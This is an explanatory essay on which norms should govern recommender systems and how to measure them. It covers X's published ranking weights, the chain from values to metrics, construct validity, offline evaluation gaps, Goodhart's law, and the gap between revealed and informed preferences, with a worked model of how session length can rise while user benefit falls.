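# Which norms should govern recommender systems, and how they can be measured

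## What recommender systems do and what a norm for them is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without that person typing a query. They fill social media feeds and video home pages, build playlists, suggest products in online shops and pick the top stories in news apps. Search engines do a related job, but they require a person to say what they are looking for, which nobody can do for a news event they have not heard of. The computer scientist Elaine Rich built an early recommender system in 1979, called Grundy, which suggested books. The field took its modern form in the 1990s with collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of other people with similar histories.

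Every recommender system puts a few items first and leaves most out. The people who build the system therefore decide what makes an item worth putting first, even if they never discuss it.

### From a pool of items to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose contributors include people who worked at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describes a design that most large systems share. The system starts with a pool of items, such as a newspaper's own articles, the music that publishers supply to a music service, or whatever users post on a social network. Moderators and automated filters remove items that break the rules. When a person opens the app, a fast and fairly crude filter cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the person is to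 react to each candidate in particular ways, such as clicking, liking, replying or pressing "not interested". The system combines those estimates into one score per item and sorts by score. Many systems finally compare the items with one another, so that the top ten are not ten versions of the same story.

The system then records what the person does as they scroll, and those records become training data for later predictions. The records show how people reacted to what they saw, but not how they would have reacted to the thousands of items the system left out.

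X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. According to X's notes to the code, its "For You" feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and on a worldwide pool of other posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the version released in August 2026, follows a single request through the system. The model makes about sixty predictions for each of a few thousand posts. The system keeps the fifty posts selected by scoring and shows the user thirty-five of them. The scoring includes several corrections. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third post keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%.

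Likes, replies, clicks and seconds of viewing are all forms of engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A click is evidence that an item was valuable to someone, but it can mislead. Platforms still rely on engagement, and Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, explains why in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026): "Engagement is easy to measure." Platforms can ask more pointed questions in surveys, but these reach only a tiny fraction of users.

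### The score, and what the weights express

The usual score is a weighted sum. For a user u and an item i:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P(action 1 | u, i) + w₂ · P(action 2 | u, i) + … + wₙ · P(action n | u, i)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take that action if shown this item. People at the company set each weight w. Signs of displeasure, such as reporting a post, carry negative weights. Many systems also add terms that don't depend on the user's reaction, such as the credibility of the source.

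A company can estimate the probabilities from data, but it can't set the weights from data alone, because past behaviour doesn't show how many likes a reply should be worth. It can tune the weights by experiment, but if it looks for the mix that brings the most people back next month, for example, it has chosen retention as the aim.

In August 2026, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and copying a post's link 20, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.21, so B goes first. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 5, A would score 0.06 and B 0.05, so A would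 go first, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are unchanged. Whoever sets the reply weight therefore decides whether a friend's holiday photo (A) ranks above a stranger's provocation (B).

The weights multiply the probability that a viewer will take an action, not the number of times people have taken it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* therefore rejects the claim that one report on X, weighted at −234, cancels 468 likes, each weighted at 0.5. A given viewer is usually very unlikely to report a given post, so reports need a large weight to have any noticeable effect. Part of the gap between 0.5 and 234 corrects for this rarity, and part reflects a judgement about how much a report should matter. An outsider cannot easily tell from the code how large each part is.

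The judgement behind other changes is more explicit. In July 2026 X changed its code to favour posts from mutuals, accounts that follow each other (Hutchinson, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, 2026). It did this by raising one number, the reply weight for an original post by a mutual, from 5 to 20. Companies revise such numbers often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Twitter stored its weights apart from the rest of the code because they needed adjusting so often. Between August and early December 2026, X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release.

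*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American X users, collected in autumn 2024. It used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and compared these with the values the users said they held. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (mean rank correlation 0.30), but the posts from those accounts that the algorithm promoted had a slightly negative correlation with their values (−0.15). Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their stated values. The posts they replied to fitted those values much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against theirs. Yet Twitter's published weights from 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user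 who argued with posts they disagreed with would be shown more of them.

That account is plausible, but the researchers say it still needs a causal test. The data on replies are limited, because the team recorded 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people and replies were a small share of engagement. The weights are also well over a year older than the feeds.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) argues that ranking by engagement looks value-free but in practice favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. The measurements by Epstein and colleagues support this only in part. Posts expressing openness to change gained, but posts about tradition, conformity and security gained most. There is stronger evidence for the more general claim that a different objective produces a different feed. When Jahanbakhsh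 and colleagues re-ranked people's feeds by values those people had chosen to turn up or down, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the mean Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

### Values, norms and metrics

A value is something that a person or group considers important, such as diversity, privacy or autonomy. A norm is a statement of what a system ought to do, usually to serve a value. A metric is a number that shows how far the system follows the norm. For example, a news publisher might value citizens' understanding of one another's politics. Its norm could be that the ten stories at the top of the app should include more than one political perspective, and its metric could be the share of top-ten lists in which human raters find constructive contributions from several perspectives. The metric's validity,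 meaning whether it captures what the publisher values, is a separate problem.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, point out that values hold across situations. Norms, by contrast, tend to belong to a context. Honesty, for example, matters among friends and strangers alike, while a rule about top-ten lists makes sense only where there is such a list.

Metrics and predictions support only descriptive claims, which are about how things are, such as "Users click more on sensational headlines." "The system should show more sensational headlines" is a normative claim, which is about how things should be. It does not follow from the first claim without a further premise, for instance that a system should show people whatever they click on most. That premise has some appeal, because clicks are choices and people often know their own tastes better than an editor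 does, but it needs an argument. The experiments in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) suggest what can go wrong when a system follows it. The paper gives the example of a reader who actually wants a sensational opinion piece but ideally wants even-handed reporting. The results suggest that she would be more likely to read the sensational piece if the system offered it, and would enjoy it more, but would also feel that her time was less well spent and be less inclined to use the service again. These findings are also descriptive, so they do not settle which of her two preferences the ranking should follow.

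Facts can still undermine a norm. The publisher's rule about political perspectives assumes that readers now see too narrow a range and that a wider range would make them more understanding. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both assumptions mixed. If either is false, the publisher may keep the value but needs a different norm.

For a long time, research on recommender systems left its normative premise unstated. Designers said they aimed to show "relevant" items, and researchers judged a system by its accuracy, meaning how well it predicted ratings or clicks that they had held back for testing. But accurate predictions don't necessarily make good recommendations, since a system can predict perfectly which headlines will fool people. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, recount how early systems tuned for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles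 on poor articles. Yahoo and Facebook, among others, responded by counting dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. That helped against clickbait, but a system tuned for time spent may encourage addiction. Meanwhile, researchers added "beyond-accuracy" aims such as diversity, novelty and fairness. Much of this work focused on fairness, which Vrijenhoek, Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *NORMalize*, describe as only one of many values a designer could consider.

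### Whose values, and in which setting

A stakeholder is anyone a system affects, most obviously its users. Creators depend on exposure, the chance that someone sees their item, which is lower for items further down the list. Platform owners need the service to earn money or, if they are a public body, to fulfil its remit. People who never use the app can also be affected, as when driving directions send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Users also care about what other users see, which is why some flag misinformation. These interests can conflict because they all depend on the same list, and only one item can be at the top.

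How much each group's interest should count depends on the setting. The case for a norm of spreading exposure widely among producers is strong on a music service. A few stars take most of the attention, and streaming is how many artists get paid. A listener who dislikes a song by an unknown band loses only about three minutes. Spotify has to satisfy both listeners and artists or one side will leave. Stray and colleagues (2021) report that the company came to call a playlist fair if it contains artists at different levels of popularity.

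Under the same norm, a news recommender would give outlets attention whether or not their reporting was true or important. Many scholars hold that the designers of a news recommender take on an editor's responsibilities. At Sweden's public broadcaster, editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

A public library is different again, because it has a duty to serve everyone and nothing to sell. Savvina Daniil, a researcher working with the national library of the Netherlands, studies how historical biases can pass through recommendations and compromise the library's commitment to inclusivity (Michiels, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2025, *NORMalize 2025*). Spreading exposure evenly over the catalogue might not help much, because if earlier librarians bought few books by some groups of authors, those groups would still get little exposure.

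### What normative thinking asks of a designer

The organizers of the NORMalize workshops on this subject use the term "normative thinking" for reflection on what a system should be, as opposed to what it currently outputs. Michiels and colleagues divide this into four tasks for the designer: identify the values that matter for the system, determine how those values would show in its recommendations, examine where they conflict, and justify prioritizing some over others.

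In the imagined library, the staff might list inclusivity, relevance and privacy as the values at stake. They then have to decide what makes a list of ten books inclusive, and they may disagree. One librarian might want authors from minority backgrounds, another books in minority languages, and a third books for people who find reading hard. If they settle on languages, inclusivity conflicts with privacy, because the system can only recommend books in a reader's first language if it knows or guesses what that language is. The staff might decide to use only the languages that readers have declared, and accept that readers who declare nothing will get a poorer service. They would then owe those readers a reason, perhaps that people who borrow books have not agreed to have the library guess at their origins. Such a reason is much easier to dispute than a weight of 0.3 in a configuration file.

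Stray and colleagues argue that an optimising system needs an objective, and that a list of harms to avoid does not supply one. A designer might prefer to start with such a list because it looks less contentious than a list of values, but a news recommender that excludes every false story still has to rank the true ones.

Michiels and colleagues state that normative thinking yields a claim about one system, given its operating environment and goals, rather than a general design standard. This suits the differences between music, news and libraries, but it also makes the norm depend heavily on who sets the goals. A company that mainly wants to lengthen viewing time could follow all four steps correctly and arrive at a norm that serves that goal, unless its users, its critics or a legislature can make it reconsider.

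## How a value is turned into a measurement

A ranking system works with numbers, so even after a designer has settled on a norm and can defend it, someone has to decide what to count. In 2013 the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed a scheme for this task, the values hierarchy, which he restates in *Design for values* (2024). It has three levels: values at the top; norms in the middle, which define what respecting a value means in a particular setting; and design requirements at the bottom, which are specific enough to build to. Designers can work down from a value, or start with an existing product and ask what each feature is for.

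The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts the example of a henhouse. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirement is at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, but a farmer could pass the inspection and still convince few people that the hens live well.

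The same post criticises the three-level diagram for leaving out conceptualisation, the step in which the designer says what the value means. If welfare means meeting a hen's natural needs, floor space and nests matter. If it means how the hen feels, the designer might measure stress instead. Van de Poel treats this step separately in his 2024 chapter and illustrates it with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect little data and delete it soon. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees what. If it means that data should flow only where the context makes it appropriate, as from patient to doctor but not to employer, the designer has to build in rules for those flows.

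For a recommender system, the chain runs from value to norm, construct, metric and target. A construct is the quality the norm is about, defined precisely enough that someone could look for signs of it. For the news publisher who wanted citizens to understand one another's politics, the construct is the range of political perspectives in a top-ten list. The metric is the share of lists that contain more than one perspective, and the target might be 60% by the end of the year.

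Part of the value can be lost at every link, including the one between value and norm, where variety may fail to bring understanding. If the team defines a perspective by party, it misses disagreements within parties and views that no party holds. If it saves money by labelling outlets instead of articles, a left-wing paper's interview with a conservative counts as left-wing. The team could also reach 60% by serving varied lists to people who already read widely, while readers with the narrowest feeds get nothing new.

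### What each discipline brings

Philosophers and lawyers supply reasons and definitions, such as why a news service owes its readers variety or what counts as discrimination. Social scientists turn these ideas into constructs and questionnaires, and design studies that can separate causes from correlations. Computer scientists write metrics that a recommender can compute for every list it produces, and then optimise them. *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), from the BEYOND workshop, also lists marketing, education and media studies in its call for papers among the fields now studying recommendation.

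These groups often fail to find one another's work. Michiels and colleagues point out that communication scientists tend to write about "personalization" or "social media algorithms", so a search for "recommender systems" misses their work. The groups also publish in different places. Researchers in the social sciences and humanities need journal articles for recognition and use conferences to discuss unfinished work. The core recommender community gathers around a technical conference and often misses critical work in journals such as *Digital Journalism*.

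Confusion also arises when researchers use the same term for different concepts. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) identifies three concepts in the research on "popularity bias". Some researchers mean that the recommended items are popular in absolute terms. Others mean that a few items get most of the recommendations. A third group means that a person's recommendations are more (or less) popular than what that person usually chooses. If a music service recommends hits to listeners who all usually choose hits, it is biased in the first two senses but not in the third.

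The difference has practical effects. Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, adopted the third concept and tested a standard recommendation model on four datasets. On three of them, the model tended to recommend items that were less popular than the ones users chose themselves. The usual remedy, which ranks popular items lower for everyone, made this mismatch worse. An unknown musician might still prefer that remedy, because a system that matches every listener's taste for hits doesn't help her reach listeners.

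Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many disputes of this sort are about values even though they look mathematical, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. They distinguish these from disputes about how best to measure an agreed concept. Popularity bias raises both kinds. No experiment could show which of the three concepts of popularity bias is right, but a team that has picked the third can largely leave statisticians to choose between comparing averages and comparing whole distributions.

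### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach took the idea from psychology, education and political science and adapted it for people who build computer systems. In their account, a measurement can be more or less valid, and claims about its validity need evidence and argument.

They pair it with reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results. As an example of unreliability, they cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Popularity lift, a common metric for the third concept of popularity bias, has a related weakness because it relies on averages. If a listener's history holds ten songs with 1,000 plays each, adding one hit with a million plays raises the average from 1,000 to about 92,000, though her taste has hardly changed.

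Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. A metric that ranked an article as a newspaper's most valued because thousands of people had left it open overnight would lack face validity. *Content validity* is more demanding because it requires the measure to cover the whole concept and nothing else. Schirmer and colleagues show that one popularity metric doesn't fully meet this requirement. The metric sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and compares the mix in a person's history with the mix in their recommendations. It ignores direction, so someone who gets too many popular items can receive the same score as someone who gets too many obscure ones. It also ignores differences in popularity within each group.

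*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same concept that there is already reason to trust. If a one-question survey and a long interview identify the same articles as worthwhile, that supports the survey. But agreement between two flawed measures proves little. Clicks and shares, for example, might both be high for an article because it provokes outrage. A measure has *discriminant validity* if it is not affected by unrelated things. Dwell time can fall short on this, because Stray and colleagues report that it can vary significantly with whether the item was the first one the person clicked in a list, which has little to do with satisfaction.

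*Predictive validity* means that a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. If answers to "was this worth your time?" capture value, people who answer yes more often should be more likely to renew a subscription. *Hypothesis validity* means that the measure's results agree with what researchers have good reason to believe about the concept. For instance, people with working controls over a feed should score higher on control than people whose controls do nothing. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two kinds of validity is not always clear. Stray and colleagues cite research in which dummy controls raised satisfaction, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of real controls, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor measure of control.

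*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of acting on a measurement. If older people read more slowly, as in an example by Stray and colleagues, dwell time will overstate their satisfaction. A team that relies on dwell time may conclude that older readers are satisfied and focus on improving the system for everyone else.

Measuring even one modest concept carefully takes a lot of work. In *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency* (2022), Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler developed a questionnaire on how transparent recommender systems seem to their users. Earlier studies had often relied on a single statement, such as "I understood why the items were recommended to me". They collected 92 candidate statements, partly from interviews, and cut them to 34. They then asked 171 people to use their own accounts on services such as Netflix or Amazon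 and rate how much they agreed with each statement. Statistical analysis left 13 statements in four groups: what data the system uses, how it works, why its output fits the user, and how to change that output. The answers were consistent (a reliability of 0.88 on a scale up to 1), and the researchers also checked that the questionnaire measured something distinct from general satisfaction. It measures only perceived transparency, so a user could agree with all 13 statements and still be wrong about how the system works.

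### Five kinds of measure

The same norm can lead to very different measurements, depending on where the team looks.

| Kind of measure | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the content | Topic or political leaning of each article | What the system offers | Whether anyone noticed or valued it |
| Exposure | How often an artist appears near the top of a list | Who gets a chance of attention | What people made of the items |
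| Behaviour logs | Clicks, plays, viewing time | What people did with items the system showed them | Why they did it, or what they would have done with other items |
| User surveys | "Was this post worth your time?" | People's own judgement | Effects they don't notice or won't admit |
| Outcomes in randomised tests | Knowledge of opposing views after a month on one of two rankings | Whether the ranking caused a difference | Later effects, or effects nobody chose to measure |

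Content features usually come from paid raters, or from models that imitate them. Stray and colleagues note that these labels are costly, can be inconsistent, and depend on who the raters are. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites research by Dokoupil and Peska showing that users' perceptions of a system's objectives differ substantially from the objectives it optimises.

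Behaviour logs are more plentiful than labels or survey answers by many orders of magnitude, which explains much of their appeal. Survey answers depend on the wording of the questions, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Many companies train a model on their few survey answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Those predictions are proxies too, and companies have to keep checking them against real answers.

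Of the five, only a randomised test can show by itself that a ranking caused an outcome. The company randomly assigns users to the old or the new ranking, so any later difference beyond ordinary noise comes from the ranking. The test works less well where users influence one another, since people on the old ranking may see posts that friends on the new one wrote or shared. It is also slow for outcomes such as political tolerance, so companies often use a quick metric instead. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to score the reliability of such substitutes, warns that a quick metric can track the real outcome well on average and still mislead for particular groups of users.

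Most published research does not include a live test. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) cites a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022 in which the vast majority of studies used only a few metrics and relied heavily on offline experiments. These experiments are the accuracy tests mentioned earlier, in which a system predicts choices that researchers have held back from an old log.

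Gaps in such logs distort the results. Suppose a new system recommends a film that a user would have loved but never came across. The log has no record of her watching it, so the film counts as a miss, and a system that repeats the old system's choices scores higher.

*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) measured how much this matters by ranking dozens of recommendation models twice, once with ordinary offline tests and once against much fuller feedback. For films, the fuller feedback came from 51 users of the MovieLens site, who said how interested they were in films suggested by several algorithms. For short videos, it came from 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, who had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos.

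On MovieLens the two rankings agreed weakly. When the aim was to put films of strong interest in the top ten, the best Kendall's tau was 0.29 out of a possible 1, and the model that did best on the fuller feedback ranked no higher than 23rd in any offline test. On the Kuaishou data, tau was negative in every design Parajuli and colleagues tried, from about −0.2 to −0.6, so offline tests tended to favour the models that did worse. The reversal may be partly due to the dataset, whose records are not in time order, and to the decision to treat viewing time as a rating, but they did not separate these causes. Still, these two datasets show that a good offline score can't be taken as evidence of what users prefer. Even perfect agreement on the Kuaishou data would have shown only that a model predicts watching, which may differ from satisfaction.

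### Raising political diversity in a news recommender

Stray and colleagues give an example of seven steps a company might take to make its news recommender show more political diversity. The example is a composite of their experience with large platforms, because companies publish little about how they build values into their systems.

1. The team studies possible side effects. Earlier attempts to create tolerance through exposure have sometimes failed, and some people react to opposing views by rejecting them, so the team tests the idea on its own users.
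2. It develops a metric. It settles on "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive, and asks human raters to judge sets of articles for it. The raters' answers become training data for a model that judges new lists.
3. It compares designs. It could show related articles from other viewpoints under each story, or change the ranking itself.
4. It builds the change, here a new ranking. Most systems score items one at a time, but diversity belongs to a whole list, and scoring lists takes more computation.
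5. It tests the change on old data and then in a randomised test with a small group of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss.
6. It sets guardrails, which are limits on how far later changes by any team may reduce diversity.
7. It keeps monitoring. Fresh ratings show whether the model still agrees with people, while surveys and fieldwork show whether users are becoming more tolerant.

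The team cares about tolerance, but by the second step its metric is a model's prediction of what raters would say about a list. Even if the prediction is accurate, tolerance might not change, and the team might learn this only at step seven, after the launch. A cautious team could do some of that work earlier by measuring tolerance during the randomised test, though this would make the test longer.

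Measurement can't settle the negotiation in step five, just as it can't settle the weights in a ranking score. A test might show that diversity rose by eight points and reading time fell by 2%, but the people who decide, who in this example all work for the company, still have to judge whether that is a good trade-off.

### Why a metric gets worse once a system optimises it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Recommender systems are especially prone to the problem because they search a huge pool of items for whatever scores highest. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law, which both *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem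 for AI* (2020) summarise.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric is the true value plus some error, so picking the top scores also picks items with lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. If value V and error E are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then an item with metric score m has an expected value of

E[V | m] = m · σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(E))

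where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, an item that scores 4 points above average on the metric is on average only 2 points above in value. A designer who knows the variances can correct for this. If the error varies more for some items, say those with sensational headlines, they will be over-represented at the top until the designer does so.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between the metric and the value no longer holds. Ten more minutes of watching may well mean that someone who watches for half an hour a day found something good, but for someone who watches for six hours it may mean that they can't stop. In *causal* Goodhart, the metric and the value are correlated, but the metric doesn't cause the value. Satisfied readers may comment more, but nagging people to comment won't satisfy them. In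 *adversarial* Goodhart, other people game the metric, as publishers did when they wrote clickbait for systems that rewarded clicks. *CHASE* (2026) studies this from the supply side, keeping the ranking system fixed while outside agents rewrite their content to suit it, which changes the whole pool from which the system chooses.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a recommender that repeatedly asks a user whether they want more or less of some quality. The user's answers lean towards whatever they have already consumed, as an addict's might. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but 986 on the actual goal, which the paper calls remarkably low. Such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows how a feedback loop can make a system score well while it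 fails the user.

Designers have several partial defences. One is a metric that is harder to game. Facebook used the ratio of clicks to shares to counter clickbait, since people may click on a misleading headline without wanting to share it. Stray and colleagues (2021) report that most large platforms later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and that these worked better than hand-made formulas. They also call the general approach reactive, because designers deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and first notice the problems that affect people like themselves.

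Another defence is to keep some measurements out of the optimisation and use them to check whether the main metric has drifted from the value. The guardrails and fresh ratings in the diversity example do this, as do interviews with users. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) proposes that the people a metric is meant to serve should judge whether the computed results reflect their goals. A team can also optimise less hard. *CHASE* cites work on language models in which training against a learned reward eventually lowered performance on a separate, more trusted reward, and other work that stops training early to limit the damage. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* goes further and sets out when a system should make no recommendation at all.

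A metric can also go out of date without anyone gaming it, when people's understanding of the value changes. Van de Poel cites Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. Its designers had to consider privacy in physical space as well as data privacy, because people felt intruded upon even when the device was not recording. A count of recordings made without consent would not have captured that complaint.

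## Giving users what they want

Behind most commercial recommender systems lies an argument that their builders seldom write out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A recommender system should serve its users.
2. Serving users means satisfying their preferences.
3. What users do reveals what they prefer.
4. So the system should rank highest the items that users are most likely to engage with.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe a similar narrative as dominant in the literature. In this narrative, the system estimates people's preferences and uses the estimates to recommend good items. They point out that it justifies recommender systems by their users' welfare and measures welfare by how well users' preferences are satisfied. In their view, recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation. Still, both premises have serious defences, and the argument based on them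 works much better for some kinds of content than others.

### Serving users and satisfying their preferences

Few people would deny that a recommender system should serve its users, although creators and bystanders have claims on it too. The usual complaint is that companies don't serve their users. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms depend on capturing attention for advertisers, and so want to keep users entertained. But that goal doesn't specify which post to show to whom at a given moment, so platforms use predicted engagement to decide. A charity with no advertisers would also need a way to choose posts and might well use predicted engagement too, so bad incentives can't be the whole problem.

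The main argument for satisfying users' preferences is that it respects their choices. A company that overrides what its users want has to claim that it knows better than millions of strangers. A system that follows preferences can serve a jazz fan and a wrestling fan without deciding whose taste is superior. Following preferences is probably the best default for music or comedy.

The premise looks weaker when more is at stake. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* objects that people can satisfy most of their consumer desires and still be miserable, and that some very depressed people want above all to stay in bed and be left alone. A video app that helped them stay in bed would satisfy their preferences without doing them much good. This is a problem for any theory that defines a good life as getting what one wants, and defenders of such theories commonly reply that only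 some desires count.

That reply requires a distinction between three kinds of preference. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour suggests, stated preferences are those the person reports when asked, and informed preferences are those the person would have if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) treats stated preferences as a proxy for what users would choose after careful thought. This proxy can fail when users lack relevant facts. For example, a man might ask for more videos from a health channel without knowing that it invents its cures, and he would no longer want them if he knew.

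Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, but designers can try to get closer to them. Stray and colleagues (2021) suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matches their goals. But the more designers correct people's actual wishes, the closer they come to overriding them. Stray and colleagues (2022) give a hard case in which a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. They ask whether the system may, or even must, refuse to show that person the dieting videos they ask for. The answer depends partly on why one defends preference satisfaction, since respect for choice weighs against refusing and concern for people's good weighs in favor of it.

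### What behaviour reveals

Economists have long trusted what people do over what they say. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the standard examples of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy online. Stating a preference takes no money and almost no time, whereas a purchase takes money and an hour of viewing takes an hour. Stafford thinks this view is partly right.

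Experiments on feeds offer further support. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence collected at a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a feed sorted mainly by time, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep coming back. In experiments in 2020, such a feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over about three months. The differences can last for years, so novelty doesn't explain them. Ranking by predicted engagement must be showing people something they want, or at least something they return for. However, the ordinary feeds also used other signals, so the differences may not be due to engagement ranking alone.

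But the same behaviour can have very different causes. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a reader whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the reader follows everything about the illness, including explainer videos and headlines about new treatments. The test results are reassuring, and the friend and the reader both move on. The feed may keep showing content about the illness, because for two weeks the reader behaved like someone who wanted to know about it.

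The system correctly inferred that the reader wanted that information, but it mistook a temporary need for a lasting taste. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, adds that watch time alone can't reliably show whether a person finished a video because they enjoyed it, because it frightened them or because they were checking whether it was true.

Trattner proposes that an explicit request should override later behaviour. If the reader pauses the topic for a month, the pause should last the month unless the reader changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt to what the reader does. A defender of engagement ranking could answer that the system will learn anyway as the reader starts to scroll past, but that may take a while, and one more article opened out of leftover worry could undo what it learned. During a pause, the reader might miss a development they would have wanted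 to know about, but they could still search for it.

Other signals are just as ambiguous. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress. Findings by Epstein and colleagues suggest that a reply on X may be an objection. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

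People's behaviour reveals their preferences best when they choose deliberately. Participants in the workshop generally found that actions that take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, matter more for whether people keep using a service. Stray and colleagues (2021) observe that many problems are less severe on search engines and shopping sites, where people express their intentions more clearly, and that the most troubling side effects often come from autoplay and endless feeds.

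### How time spent can rise while the user's benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this idea mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, not exploit them, but it can see only how long they stay.

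Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self, called system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The thoughtful self, system 2, plans ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants another.
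- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the thoughtful self is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net benefit of v − W per item. In the second, the thoughtful self has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives

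average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the thoughtful self wants five items on average. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
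|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions grow from 5 items to 14 while the user's benefit falls from 10 to 1. The platform sees only session length, in the middle column, which looks like steady success until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

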